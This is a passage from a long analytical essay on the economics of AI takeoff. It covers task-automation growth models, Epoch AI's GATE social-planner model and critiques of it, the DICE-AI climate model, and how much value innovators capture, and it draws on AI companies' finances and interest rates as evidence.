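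*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for capital. In its model, machines become more productive at a task as they gather data about it. When tasks are poor substitutes for each other, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, and the economy approaches full automation in the long run. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is high, however, tasks that already have plenty of data can attract more capital, which produces more data and draws in still more capital. Automation might then remain confined to a small group of very productive tasks.

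At least inside AI research, a company that wants progress to keep accelerating has to pay for gains in efficiency as well as capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, which determines how much of the research AI could do, from efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers a company can run. Without gains in capability, the tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of research costs and eventually determine how fast research advances. The number of automated researchers stays fixed if efficiency doesn't improve, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential progress when each improvement is harder than the last.

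Abundant labour could weaken the incentive to automate the remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, displaced workers move into the tasks that AI can't yet do. Once AI can do more than a certain share of tasks, labour is no longer scarce, and wages fall until a worker costs no more than the capital that would replace her. Automating another task then saves an employer nothing until the economy has built up more capital. Investors might therefore lose interest partway through takeoff. But if displaced workers lack the skills for the remaining jobs, the bottleneck persists and investors can still profit from removing it.

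Korinek and Suh also expect the return on computing power to change over time. It may be very high at first because computing is scarce. After enough investment, which could take a long time, computing earns the same return as other forms of capital.

The equal-returns condition can also determine a number that other models leave open. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's growth models, a fraction f of all investment goes to AI workers and the rest to ordinary capital, with f set from outside the model. They take labour's share of output to be 70%. If investors instead choose f so that the last dollar earns the same in both, and both kinds of capital wear out at the same rate, they would put 70% of their money into AI workers once these far outnumber people. This covers building and running AI workers, not researching better ones, and it depends on AI being able to replace workers completely.

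### Automating old tasks or creating new ones

Bottlenecks give inventors a choice, because they can automate the work that people still do or create new work in which people are better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, model this choice. A fixed number of scientists divide their time between automating existing tasks and inventing new ones, such as those of the radiology technicians of 1990. They go wherever the value of their work is higher, so both kinds of research continue only if:

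tasks automated per scientist × value of each = tasks created per scientist × value of each

Automation is valuable when labour is expensive compared with machines. But inventors start with the tasks that people do least well, so people have a larger advantage in each successive task. Wages rise more slowly than this advantage, so the saving from replacing people shrinks. A burst of automation therefore makes it less profitable to automate further and more profitable to create new tasks for people, and in time employment and labour's share of income can return to their earlier levels.

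Acemoglu and Restrepo find two exceptions that matter for AI. If machines stay cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, new tasks for people are never worth inventing and companies automate everything. If automation research becomes permanently easier, scientists move into it and employment settles at a lower level. Productivity growth can slow during this change, because automation draws scientists away from inventing new tasks, which would have been more useful.

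The self-correction also relies on an unusual patent rule, under which an inventor who automates a task must pay the owner of the technology it replaces and so gains only from the improvement. When Acemoglu and Restrepo drop this rule, inventors no longer consider how cheaply the old technology did the job. If, in addition, the next task is no harder to automate than the last, the balance becomes unstable and the economy moves towards complete automation or none. AI companies do not generally pay the suppliers whose products they displace, so the unstable version may be closer to reality.

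Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental steps. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, is a new occupation, but it consists of setting a goal, drafting text, reading the result and judging it. If AI can do each of those steps, inventing new jobs won't create work that only people can do.

A takeoff forecast requires both the direction of research and its total amount, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts only the direction because it holds the number of scientists fixed.

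### AI research compared with other research

Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. At that rate, it would spend about $12 billion a year, not counting researchers' pay.

Three older outside figures give a sense of scale. PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade group, reported that its members spent about $100 billion on research in 2022. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, reported that businesses spent about $690 billion on research in the United States that year. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, invested about $209 billion in the United States in 2024, according to the data firm PitchBook.

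| Spending | Period | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use | first half of 2026, doubled | about 12 |
| AI software research worldwide, Davidson's estimate | early 2020s | about 20 |
| Research by PhRMA's members | 2022 | about 100 |
| US venture capital | 2024 | about 209 |
| Capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms | 2025 | 380 |
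| All US business research | 2022 | about 690 |

These categories overlap, and capital expenditure pays for much besides research. But the computing that one AI company now uses for research is worth more than half of what Davidson thought the whole world was spending on AI software research, and about an eighth of what PhRMA's members spent. AI research is no longer small compared with other industries' research, so it has less room to grow just by drawing money away from those industries.

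The same figures allow a rough check of the two-sector formula. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If revenue measured the payoff and ε were one half, research spending should have grown almost 200-fold, but computing for research grew about fivefold. The company says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in 2025 it was already spending based on revenue it hoped to earn later. Current revenue is therefore a poor measure of the payoff investors expect, and using it in the formula would greatly exaggerate how sharply spending responds.

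### Whether AI displaces other investment

According to PitchBook, AI companies received about 46% of American venture capital in 2024, up from less than 10% a decade earlier. Investors may have moved money from other start-ups, as in the fixed-budget example, or AI may have attracted money that would not otherwise have gone to start-ups. The change in share is consistent with both explanations, so a researcher would have to estimate how much other start-ups would have raised without the AI boom to tell them apart.

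Amounts raised can also exaggerate how much AI takes from other uses. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Money in a bank or in government bonds doesn't tie up engineers or chip factories, and other borrowers can use it until it is spent. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the planned share sale could raise as much as $100 billion more, which would make it the largest ever. Buyers may sell other shares to pay for it, which would lower the prices of those shares and make it harder for other companies to raise money. But the sellers of Anthropic's shares would have cash to spend or lend.

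Displacement is easier to see in physical resources. Phone makers get fewer chips as soon as a factory switches to making AI chips. The effect on takeoff depends on which activities lose resources. If AI research takes engineers from banks, AI progress speeds up and banking suffers. If it takes money or staff from designing better chips or building power stations, spending on AI research rises now, but AI research will have less of the computing power it needs in a few years.

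## GATE: a model in which AI investment is chosen

Epoch AI released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. In the model, a social planner chooses between more AI research now and more computing power later. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among household consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides the world's effective compute between training better AI systems and running existing ones.

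These choices drive a feedback loop. Investment raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. Davidson's simulation contains much the same loop, but the planner in GATE knows what effects the loop will have and chooses how much to invest accordingly.

### From spending to effective compute

The planner can raise effective compute by buying chips, by paying for research into better chips, or by paying for research into better software. Both kinds of research follow the semi-endogenous rule, which *GATE* writes for percentage growth:

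growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × research spending^λ

Here θ (theta) is the overall productivity of research. Epoch AI sets it so that efficiency initially grows at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. In this form of the rule, a higher φ means progress gets harder more quickly. By default λ is 0.14, so doubling the software research budget raises growth in software efficiency from 70% to about 77% a year. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4, based on work on the chess program Stockfish, and lowered it because part of any extra spending only raises the price of the same research.

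Progress also slows as it nears physical and mathematical limits. By default, hardware can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, and software 10,000 times. The growth rate is scaled down in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. Once software has improved a hundredfold, for example, two of its four orders of magnitude remain, so it advances at half the rate the equation gives.

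Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware only helps when somebody buys new chips. About 30% of the computing stock wears out each year. Suppose the planner spends just enough to replace what wears out. If software efficiency doubles, effective compute doubles. If new chips become twice as efficient instead, effective compute is only 30% higher after a year. The planner could speed this up by buying more chips, but GATE makes each chip more expensive when the stock grows quickly.

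### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE covers both physical and cognitive tasks and ranks them from easiest to hardest for AI. AI can do 10% of them when the simulation starts in 2025. Epoch AI inferred that figure mainly from the share of world output spent on computing, so the figure is more a way to fit the model to the economy than a measurement of what AI could do.

The share stays at 10% until AI reaches a threshold of effective compute. It then rises by the same amount with every order of magnitude until AI can do everything:

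share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (orders of magnitude past the threshold ÷ 5.9)

Full automation requires 10^36.5 floating point operations by default, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's Bio Anchors. The threshold is roughly 10^30.5, about six orders of magnitude lower. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25.

The planner can cover part of this distance by giving an AI system more computing power while it runs, which lets it do harder tasks, for example by reasoning for longer. Every two orders of magnitude of extra running compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute, up to a limit of five orders of magnitude replacing two and a half. With the default values, the paper's formulas then imply that a training run of about 10^28 operations is enough to reach the threshold, and one of about 10^34 is enough for full automation.

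GATE starts with enough computing power to run AI at 10^28 operations a year, and the planner could reach the threshold in little more than a year by using all of it for training. If the largest training run instead kept growing by five orders of magnitude a decade, which Epoch AI took as the trend, reaching the threshold would take almost five years.

Relying on extra running compute is expensive, though. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any so far, performing it takes 100 times as much computing power as it would after such a run. The planner must also decide how many "digital workers" to assign to each task that AI can do:

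digital workers on a task = computing power assigned to it ÷ computing power that matches one person

In GATE, one digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. The model's initial computing power could supply ten trillion workers for the easiest tasks but only 10,000 for the hardest. A planner who put all computing power into training would have a very capable system but no computing power left to run it.

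### From automated tasks to output

GATE adds up the people and digital workers on each task, then combines all the tasks into one quantity called effective labour:

effective labour = (average of work^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

"Work" is the number of workers on a task, human or digital. The exponent ρ (rho) is −0.65 by default, which gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Tasks are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and the tasks that only people can do limit how much the other tasks can add. The table shows how much effective labour the formula gives if digital workers are unlimited on every automated task, on a scale where an economy without AI is 1.

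| Share of tasks automated | Most effective labour if people move to the remaining tasks | Most effective labour if people can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | about 350 | 35 |

By default, people move freely. Output then follows from:

output = A × effective labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

A is economy-wide productivity, which GATE holds constant. With 30% of tasks automated, output can be at most about 80% higher than without AI, unless the planner also builds more ordinary capital. The Baumol effect therefore limits the size of the economy at each level of automation. It limits growth much less while automation is increasing quickly, because each newly automated task raises the limit on output and frees people to work on the remaining tasks.

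### How the planner decides

Two constraints apply in every year:

consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ output

computing for training + computing for running AI ≤ effective compute

Within these limits, the planner maximises the well-being of an average household over time:

total well-being = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

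Consumption per person is c. The discount rate β (beta), 5% a year, makes future well-being count for less than well-being today. Population grows at the rate n, 0.25% a year, which partly offsets the discount because more people benefit later. The exponent η (eta) describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default of 1.45, another dollar is worth 37% as much to a household once it is twice as rich.

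This last feature makes the planner reluctant to give up consumption today for the sake of a much richer future. Economists derive a simple rule from objectives of this kind:

required return = β + η × growth in consumption per person

The last dollar of investment must return 7.9% if consumption per person grows at 2% a year, and 34% if it grows at 20%. Under the equal-returns condition, the planner requires the same return from chips, both kinds of research and ordinary capital. The 34% required at the faster growth rate is much higher than an investor's discount rate of 10%, so if the planner still invests heavily during a boom, it is because automation in GATE has extremely high returns.

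The equations are too complicated to solve by algebra, so a computer searches for the best path. For each year, it makes three choices about ordinary capital and AI research, one about computing hardware, and one about how to split effective compute. It starts with a guess for every choice in every year, then repeatedly adjusts them all to raise total well-being, a method called gradient descent, until it meets a stopping rule. The results cover 80 years, but the search covers 160, because a planner who expected the world to end in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then.

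The program sets investment for 2025 and for 2060 together, so the planner has perfect foresight and chooses first-year spending knowing what AI will be able to do decades later. The search can settle on an investment path that is good but not the best. To catch such errors, Epoch AI solves a simpler version of the problem and checks that its solution is no better than the main one.

### What GATE recommends

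Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that with the default settings, the planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. World output would grow by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% in a normal year. Growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do as little as 30% of tasks, and 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

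Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE*, published three months earlier, puts the immediate investment slightly lower, at 20% of world output. It gives no exact date for full automation. Even with modest returns to research, the world could build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and the economic acceleration would take about ten years.

Actual spending in 2025 was far below the planner's $25 trillion. The capital expenditure of the five largest American technology firms was $380 billion, about a 65th as much. Even if the rest of the world had spent another $380 billion on AI, the planner's investment would have been over 30 times the total.

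Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the recommendation by noting that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. But a social planner gains only from extra output, not from income moving from workers to the owners of AI, since both belong to the same average household. Wages are still a reasonable guide to the gain, because in GATE a second workforce as large as the present one would raise output by 57%, or about $60 trillion a year, if capital stayed the same.

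Such sums can justify huge spending early on. As a rough illustration, suppose full automation is ten years away and would add $50 trillion a year, and extra investment could bring it forward by one year. The world would gain $50 trillion nine years from now, worth about $21 trillion today at a discount rate of 10%. The planner therefore moves money out of ordinary capital and into chip factories and data centres long before AI produces much of value.

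GATE's developers don't believe either result as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho call growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less than the model's planner. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work, or follow each other. They may also have noticed something that the model gets wrong. The model has optional settings that account for research benefits that firms can't capture and for doubts about how far automation will go. These settings reduce the planner's initial investment from 24% to 15% of world output, which is still far above the record.

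Potlogea and Ho nonetheless take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak because the default planner is certain that enough computing power will automate every task, including physical tasks, even though the model has no robots to do them. Someone who gave that outcome a 10% probability would have good reason to invest much less.

### Which settings matter most

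According to Epoch AI's documentation, four settings affect the model's results most: the effective compute needed for full automation, the distance between the threshold and full automation, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI allows the compute requirement to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. In Davidson's own test, the same requirement had the largest effect and the same kind of gap had the second largest. Letting a planner choose investment has therefore not made the forecast less dependent on technical guesses.

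The strength of the bottlenecks between tasks matters less than Epoch AI's team had expected. Potlogea and Ho made tasks much harder to substitute for each other and usually still found rapid growth. This is partly because displaced workers in the model can change tasks freely, although real workers would need time to retrain. Even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, automating half of them would let twice as many people work on each of the others. Effective labour could then double, which would raise output by 57% even without more capital.

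Most of the defaults in the documentation match the March 2025 paper, but the returns to research do not. The documentation lists 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency for each doubling of research spending, and 1.25 for software. The paper's values for λ and φ imply only about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. The difference arises because the paper calculates φ from a λ of 0.4 and then uses a λ of 0.14 in the model.

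For hardware, the documentation's figure is easier to defend. Davidson's estimate of 5.2 compares progress with dollars of research spending, so it already reflects higher prices, and the paper in effect adjusts for them twice. For software, if research spending keeps growing, each tenfold increase eventually makes software about 18 times as efficient with the documentation's figure, but less than three times as efficient with the paper's. These returns are among the four most important settings, and Potlogea and Ho refer readers to the paper for the defaults behind their results, so anyone trying to reproduce those results should check both versions.

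### What the planner leaves out

Epoch AI used a planner to avoid "making potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". To model companies instead, it would have had to decide how many of them compete, what they charge for AI and whether they learn from each other's discoveries. Each decision would have changed how much the companies invest, and there is little evidence to guide these decisions.

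According to Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, this shortcut does no harm if markets exist for everything that matters, competition is perfect and whoever pays for research receives its full benefit. Under those conditions, companies acting in their own interest invest exactly as the planner would. The AI industry meets none of these conditions well. A few companies build the most capable systems, and each learns from what the others publish and sell.

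The planner also avoids costs that companies can't. GATE has a single training run that continues throughout the simulation, whereas real companies each pay to train their own systems and repeat much of the same work. Epoch AI defends this simplification by arguing that a few large runs account for most training compute. The planner lets everyone use a trained system for no more than the cost of running it. A company has to charge more to recover what it spent on training, so customers use less AI and the economy gains less from each advance.

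GATE has no markets, and therefore no prices, wages or interest rates. Epoch AI regrets this, partly because prices reflect what people expect and would allow an early test of the model. Actual interest rates already offer a rough test. Under the rule for the required return, households that expected consumption to grow by 20% a year would lend only at a return of about 34%. Governments could borrow at a small fraction of that rate in 2025 and 2026, so most lenders evidently did not expect growth close to GATE's.

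The planner also cannot invest in most kinds of research. GATE holds the economy's general productivity constant, so nobody in it can pay for better medicines, crops or engines. The planner weighs AI against ordinary capital and consumption, but does not face the fund manager's choice between AI research and drug trials. If the model included other kinds of research, some of the money that goes to AI in GATE might go to them instead.

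Epoch AI believes that leaving out general productivity makes GATE's growth estimates too cautious, since AI could also speed up research in other fields. If it did, AI would be worth more and the planner might invest even more in it. But including general productivity could also reduce investment slightly, because people who expect steady progress without AI have slightly less to gain from automation, and less reason to make sacrifices for it, than people in GATE, who would hardly get richer without AI. The net effect on AI investment is unclear. Epoch AI left general productivity out because including it can make growth accelerate without limit, and its method for finding the best path then stops working.

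### Golub's review and the wider criticism

Golub recommended publication and praised the distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. To his knowledge, no earlier economic model had included it. His only real disagreement was with the idea that labour accumulates in the form of digital workers. He argued that companies can switch these workers on and off as needed, and that algorithms, software and specialised equipment accumulate instead. He considered the fixed ρ a significant limitation, because the relationship between people and AI is likely to change over the decades that GATE covers. An early AI system that handles routine work may make experienced staff more valuable, while a later one may manage or replace them. Golub thought that several of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ varied over time or between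 industries. Epoch AI concedes in the paper that its treatment is too simple.

He also questioned whether the world underinvests in AI research. Companies ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, but they also ignore some of the dangers, such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. In a market where the winner takes most of the profit, they may even spend too much to get ahead. The planner ignores the dangers too, because well-being in GATE depends only on consumption. Potlogea and Ho accept that anyone who concludes from the model that investment is too low must also weigh these harms.

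As a practical remedy, Golub suggested that Epoch AI could add taxes and subsidies that push investment above or below the planner's level, then see how the path changes. He called this the lowest-hanging fruit for further research and expected large effects on timelines. Epoch AI's list of future work begins with a full market version of the model.

Other economists doubt the results because they expect much less from AI. Potlogea and Ho cite Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years. Critics who share this doubt say GATE ignores the slow spread of new technology, the need for robots and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers criticise GATE for the opposite reason. They think AI could improve its own software very quickly without many more chips or much economic growth. GATE can't reproduce such rapid improvement unless the whole economy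 grows by more than 1,000% a year.

Potlogea and Ho reply that they added the engineering of AI to a standard economic model, set its parameters using the available evidence, and found rapid growth more often than not. They say confident sceptics should therefore explain which part is wrong. That is a fair demand, but sceptics can reasonably point to the model's lack of robots and the planner's certainty about automation. Potlogea and Ho also argue that criticism from both sides counts against extreme confidence in either direction. This doesn't make the model's results a sensible middle estimate, because the errors would cancel out only if they were about equally large, and nobody has measured them.

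### A planner who invests much less

A newer model shows that having a social planner choose investment does little by itself to determine a model's results. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a climate model in which a social planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In their version, DICE-AI, the planner can also invest in AI capital. This capital raises productivity growth and automates tasks, and the automation increases the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

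Ye and colleagues consider two scenarios. If AI resembles earlier computing and communications technology, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1% by 2100.

In the more modest future, the best rate of AI investment first falls and later rises. Without climate damage, it is about 2.1% of world output in 2050 and 3.7% in 2100. Ye and colleagues attribute this U shape to faster productivity growth combined with capital deepening, or more capital per worker. The most likely sequence, given how the model works, is that AI capital is scarce at first and earns a high return. As the planner builds more, each addition earns less, and the prospect of a richer future gives households less reason to save. Later, faster productivity growth and wider automation raise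 the return on capital again, and the planner devotes a growing share of output to AI.

Climate damage reduces the future return on AI capital and so lowers investment. In the scenario that resembles the Industrial Revolution, the planner invests 5.1% of output in AI in 2100 if governments do little about emissions, and 12.7% if they limit warming to 2°C.

Even that is only about half of what GATE's planner would have spent in 2025. Both models use a social planner with foresight, so the planner can't explain the difference. In GATE, a known amount of computing power will replace all human work, and every year of delay causes an extremely large loss. In DICE-AI, AI raises growth by at most a few percentage points over 75 years, so there is little reason to hurry. DICE-AI doesn't model effective compute or the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of it, so it can't give a takeoff length.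 But the fixed growth rates of the Full Takeoff Model rule out DICE-AI's falling and rising path.

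## What private firms gain from AI research, and how rivalry changes their spending

GATE's planner counts every benefit of AI research, whoever receives it, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for. This is a reason to expect companies to spend less than the planner. But a company also profits by taking customers from a rival, which a planner wouldn't count as a gain because the money only moves from one company to another. Rivalry is therefore a reason to expect companies to spend more.

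### How much of the value innovators keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices. Innovators kept about 7% of the value at first, by his estimate, and competition then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. If an innovation benefits society equally every year forever, these two figures combine as follows:

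capture share = share kept at first × r ÷ (r + δ)

Here r is the discount rate and δ (delta) is the rate at which profits erode. A discount rate of 9% roughly reproduces Nordhaus's result, since 7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 2.2%.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over all innovation, but a company deciding whether to expand its research needs to know what the next project would earn. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, comes closer to estimating this, using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. It used patents to measure how similar two companies' technologies were, and sales to measure how much they competed for customers. A company became more productive when companies with similar technology did research, but its stock-market value fell when companies selling similar products did. The benefits outweighed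 the losses, and research earned society a return of about 55%, compared with about 21% for the company that paid for it.

By that measure, companies received about 38% of the return on additional research, far more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. One reason for the difference is that Bloom and his colleagues measured society's return by what companies produced, which leaves out much of what customers gain from lower prices. Neither study covers AI, and both describe periods when imitation was slower than it is in AI now.

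### Falling prices and fast imitation in AI

The price of AI of a given quality has fallen steeply. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the research firm Morningstar found that processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents by October 2026. A company still selling AI of that quality would need 34 times as much usage to earn the same revenue. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are on average only about four months behind proprietary models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

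If a company's advantage halved every four months, profits would erode at a rate of about 208% a year in the formula above. Even a company that kept half the value at first would then capture only 50% × 9 ÷ (9 + 208), or about 2%.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because many customers keep paying for the best model after cheaper ones have caught up with its predecessor. Open models handled more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money developers spent there.

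Falling prices also hurt profits less if costs fall with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. It recovered to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). So OpenAI's costs fell along with its prices, but it kept about the same share of each dollar as in 2024.

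### GATE's settings for spillovers and doubt

Epoch AI gives users of GATE two optional settings that make the planner behave more like real investors. One of them covers spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. The user chooses a number ξ (xi), which Epoch AI calls the research wedge, and the planner then underestimates what research will achieve:

growth rate the planner expects = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending ÷ ξ)^λ

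With a wedge of 2, the planner expects $100 billion of research to achieve only what $50 billion actually would, so the planner spends less on research. The same wedge applies to hardware and software research, but not to buying chips.

The wedge is much weaker than it looks. Because the planner already expects steeply diminishing returns, halving the apparent amount of research lowers the apparent return only slightly:

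return the planner sees on the last dollar = true return ÷ ξ^λ

At the default λ of 0.14, a wedge of 2 lowers the return the planner sees by 9%, and a wedge of 10 lowers it by 28%. A user would need a wedge of about 1,000 to lower it to 38% of the true return, the share in Bloom and his colleagues' results. Anyone who enters the inverse of a capture share as the wedge will therefore greatly underestimate the fall in investment, unless the program applies the wedge differently from the paper. These figures include a factor of 1/ξ that the corresponding equations in *GATE* leave out. Without it, a wedge above one would raise the return the planner sees, contrary to Epoch AI's description.

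Epoch AI also assumes that the planner never learns that research is more productive than it expected, and so keeps to its original plan. Real companies would notice this, but a company that cannot charge for a spillover has no reason to spend more after discovering it.

In the other setting, the planner is uncertain how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible relationships between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. They are identical at first, but in all except one, progress stops before full automation. The planner gives each a probability and chooses the investments that maximise expected well-being. Whenever AI passes a level at which progress might have stopped, the planner rules out that possibility and recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

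For example, a planner might believe there is a 50% chance that AI will stop after automating 30% of tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 60%, and a 20% chance that it will automate all of them. Once AI passes 30%, the planner's probability of full automation rises to 40%. Once it passes 60%, the planner is certain of full automation. The planner invests little while in doubt and more as the doubts disappear, so money that might have been invested in AI early is invested during takeoff instead. This resembles Davidson's wake-up, except that the increase follows from what the planner has observed.

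The setting can't represent a boom that ends in disappointment. Epoch AI assumes that full automation really is possible, so events can only make the planner more optimistic. Neither setting includes rival companies. A user can enter a wedge below one to make the planner invest too much in research, but has to choose the size of the excess in advance. The lower initial investment Potlogea and Ho found with these settings therefore reflects spillovers and doubt, but not competition.

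### Where the money comes from

A company can fund research from revenue, share sales or borrowing. OpenAI has relied heavily on investors. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, nearly one and a half times its revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Investors have clearly been willing to pay large sums before any profits arrive, though this doesn't directly refute Davidson's suggestion of a $5 billion limit, because OpenAI's research budget covers more than one training run.

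Of the two leading independent AI companies, OpenAI now depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned.

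OpenAI's forecasts also show how quickly the timing of spending can change. In February 2026 it expected to burn $25 billion of cash that year and $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The two-year total barely changed, from $82 billion to $85 billion, but much more of it fell in the first year. Cash burn depends on revenue as well as spending, so these figures are only a rough guide to the timing of research.

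Even current revenue is hard to measure. In September 2026, a figure of about $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's annual revenue, but the company then put it at about $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on a Wall Street Journal report, says that revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. Investors had meanwhile cut its planned funding round by $10 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Disappointing revenue can thus reduce the money available for research, an effect that the Full Takeoff Model does not include.

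Anthropic has raised more money than it currently needs. It expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its stock-market listing in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But it has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whether or not customers want the capacity. TechCentral.ie calculates that this equals almost 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026. At the third-quarter pace, it would be about six years. Including contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned would nearly double the total, which helps explain why published estimates of its commitments vary widely.

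Customers pay Anthropic for what they use, but many of its costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could therefore lead it to default on its financing. Lenders have allowed for this risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and Mowshowitz puts the yield on its junior debt, which it would repay last in a bankruptcy, at about 8.5%. GATE's planner can't go bankrupt, so it can keep investing through several bad years that might ruin a company.

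Long contracts for computing power also slow companies' response to bad news. A company that has to pay for the computing power anyway will use it, so research may continue for some time after investors lose confidence.

### Interest rates and share prices as evidence

Interest rates offer a way to check whether investors expect a fast takeoff. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that rates should rise if people expect advanced AI soon, whether they think it will turn out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Adding the second reason to the rule for GATE's required return gives:

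required return = β + yearly risk of extinction + η × growth in consumption per person

With consumption growing at 2% a year, a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise GATE's required return from 7.9% to 12.9%. Chow and his co-authors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, because long-term American government bonds then paid less than 2% a year after inflation.

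The formula gives a rate well above 2% even for ordinary growth, so the argument depends less on the level of rates than on whether they would rise with expected growth. Chow and his co-authors present evidence that they would, showing that inflation-adjusted rates have tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

Critics have replied that bond prices may be wrong for a long time. An investor who bets on higher interest rates makes money only once other investors change their minds, and if AI causes human extinction, she has little time to spend it. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down. And if AI makes a few shareholders rich while most lenders' incomes hardly change, those lenders have no reason to demand higher rates.

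In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell after major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It would be odd for a better AI system to have either effect, so the simple link from AI to interest rates may be incomplete.

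Share prices are easier to connect with AI but harder to interpret. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. At a required return of 10%, profits of $175 billion a year forever would justify that price, as would $282 billion a year if the profits begin five years later. Both amounts are less than 1% of the $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. A buyer might therefore expect AI to do almost all work and Anthropic to keep a tiny share of the value, or AI to do much less and Anthropic to keep a large share.

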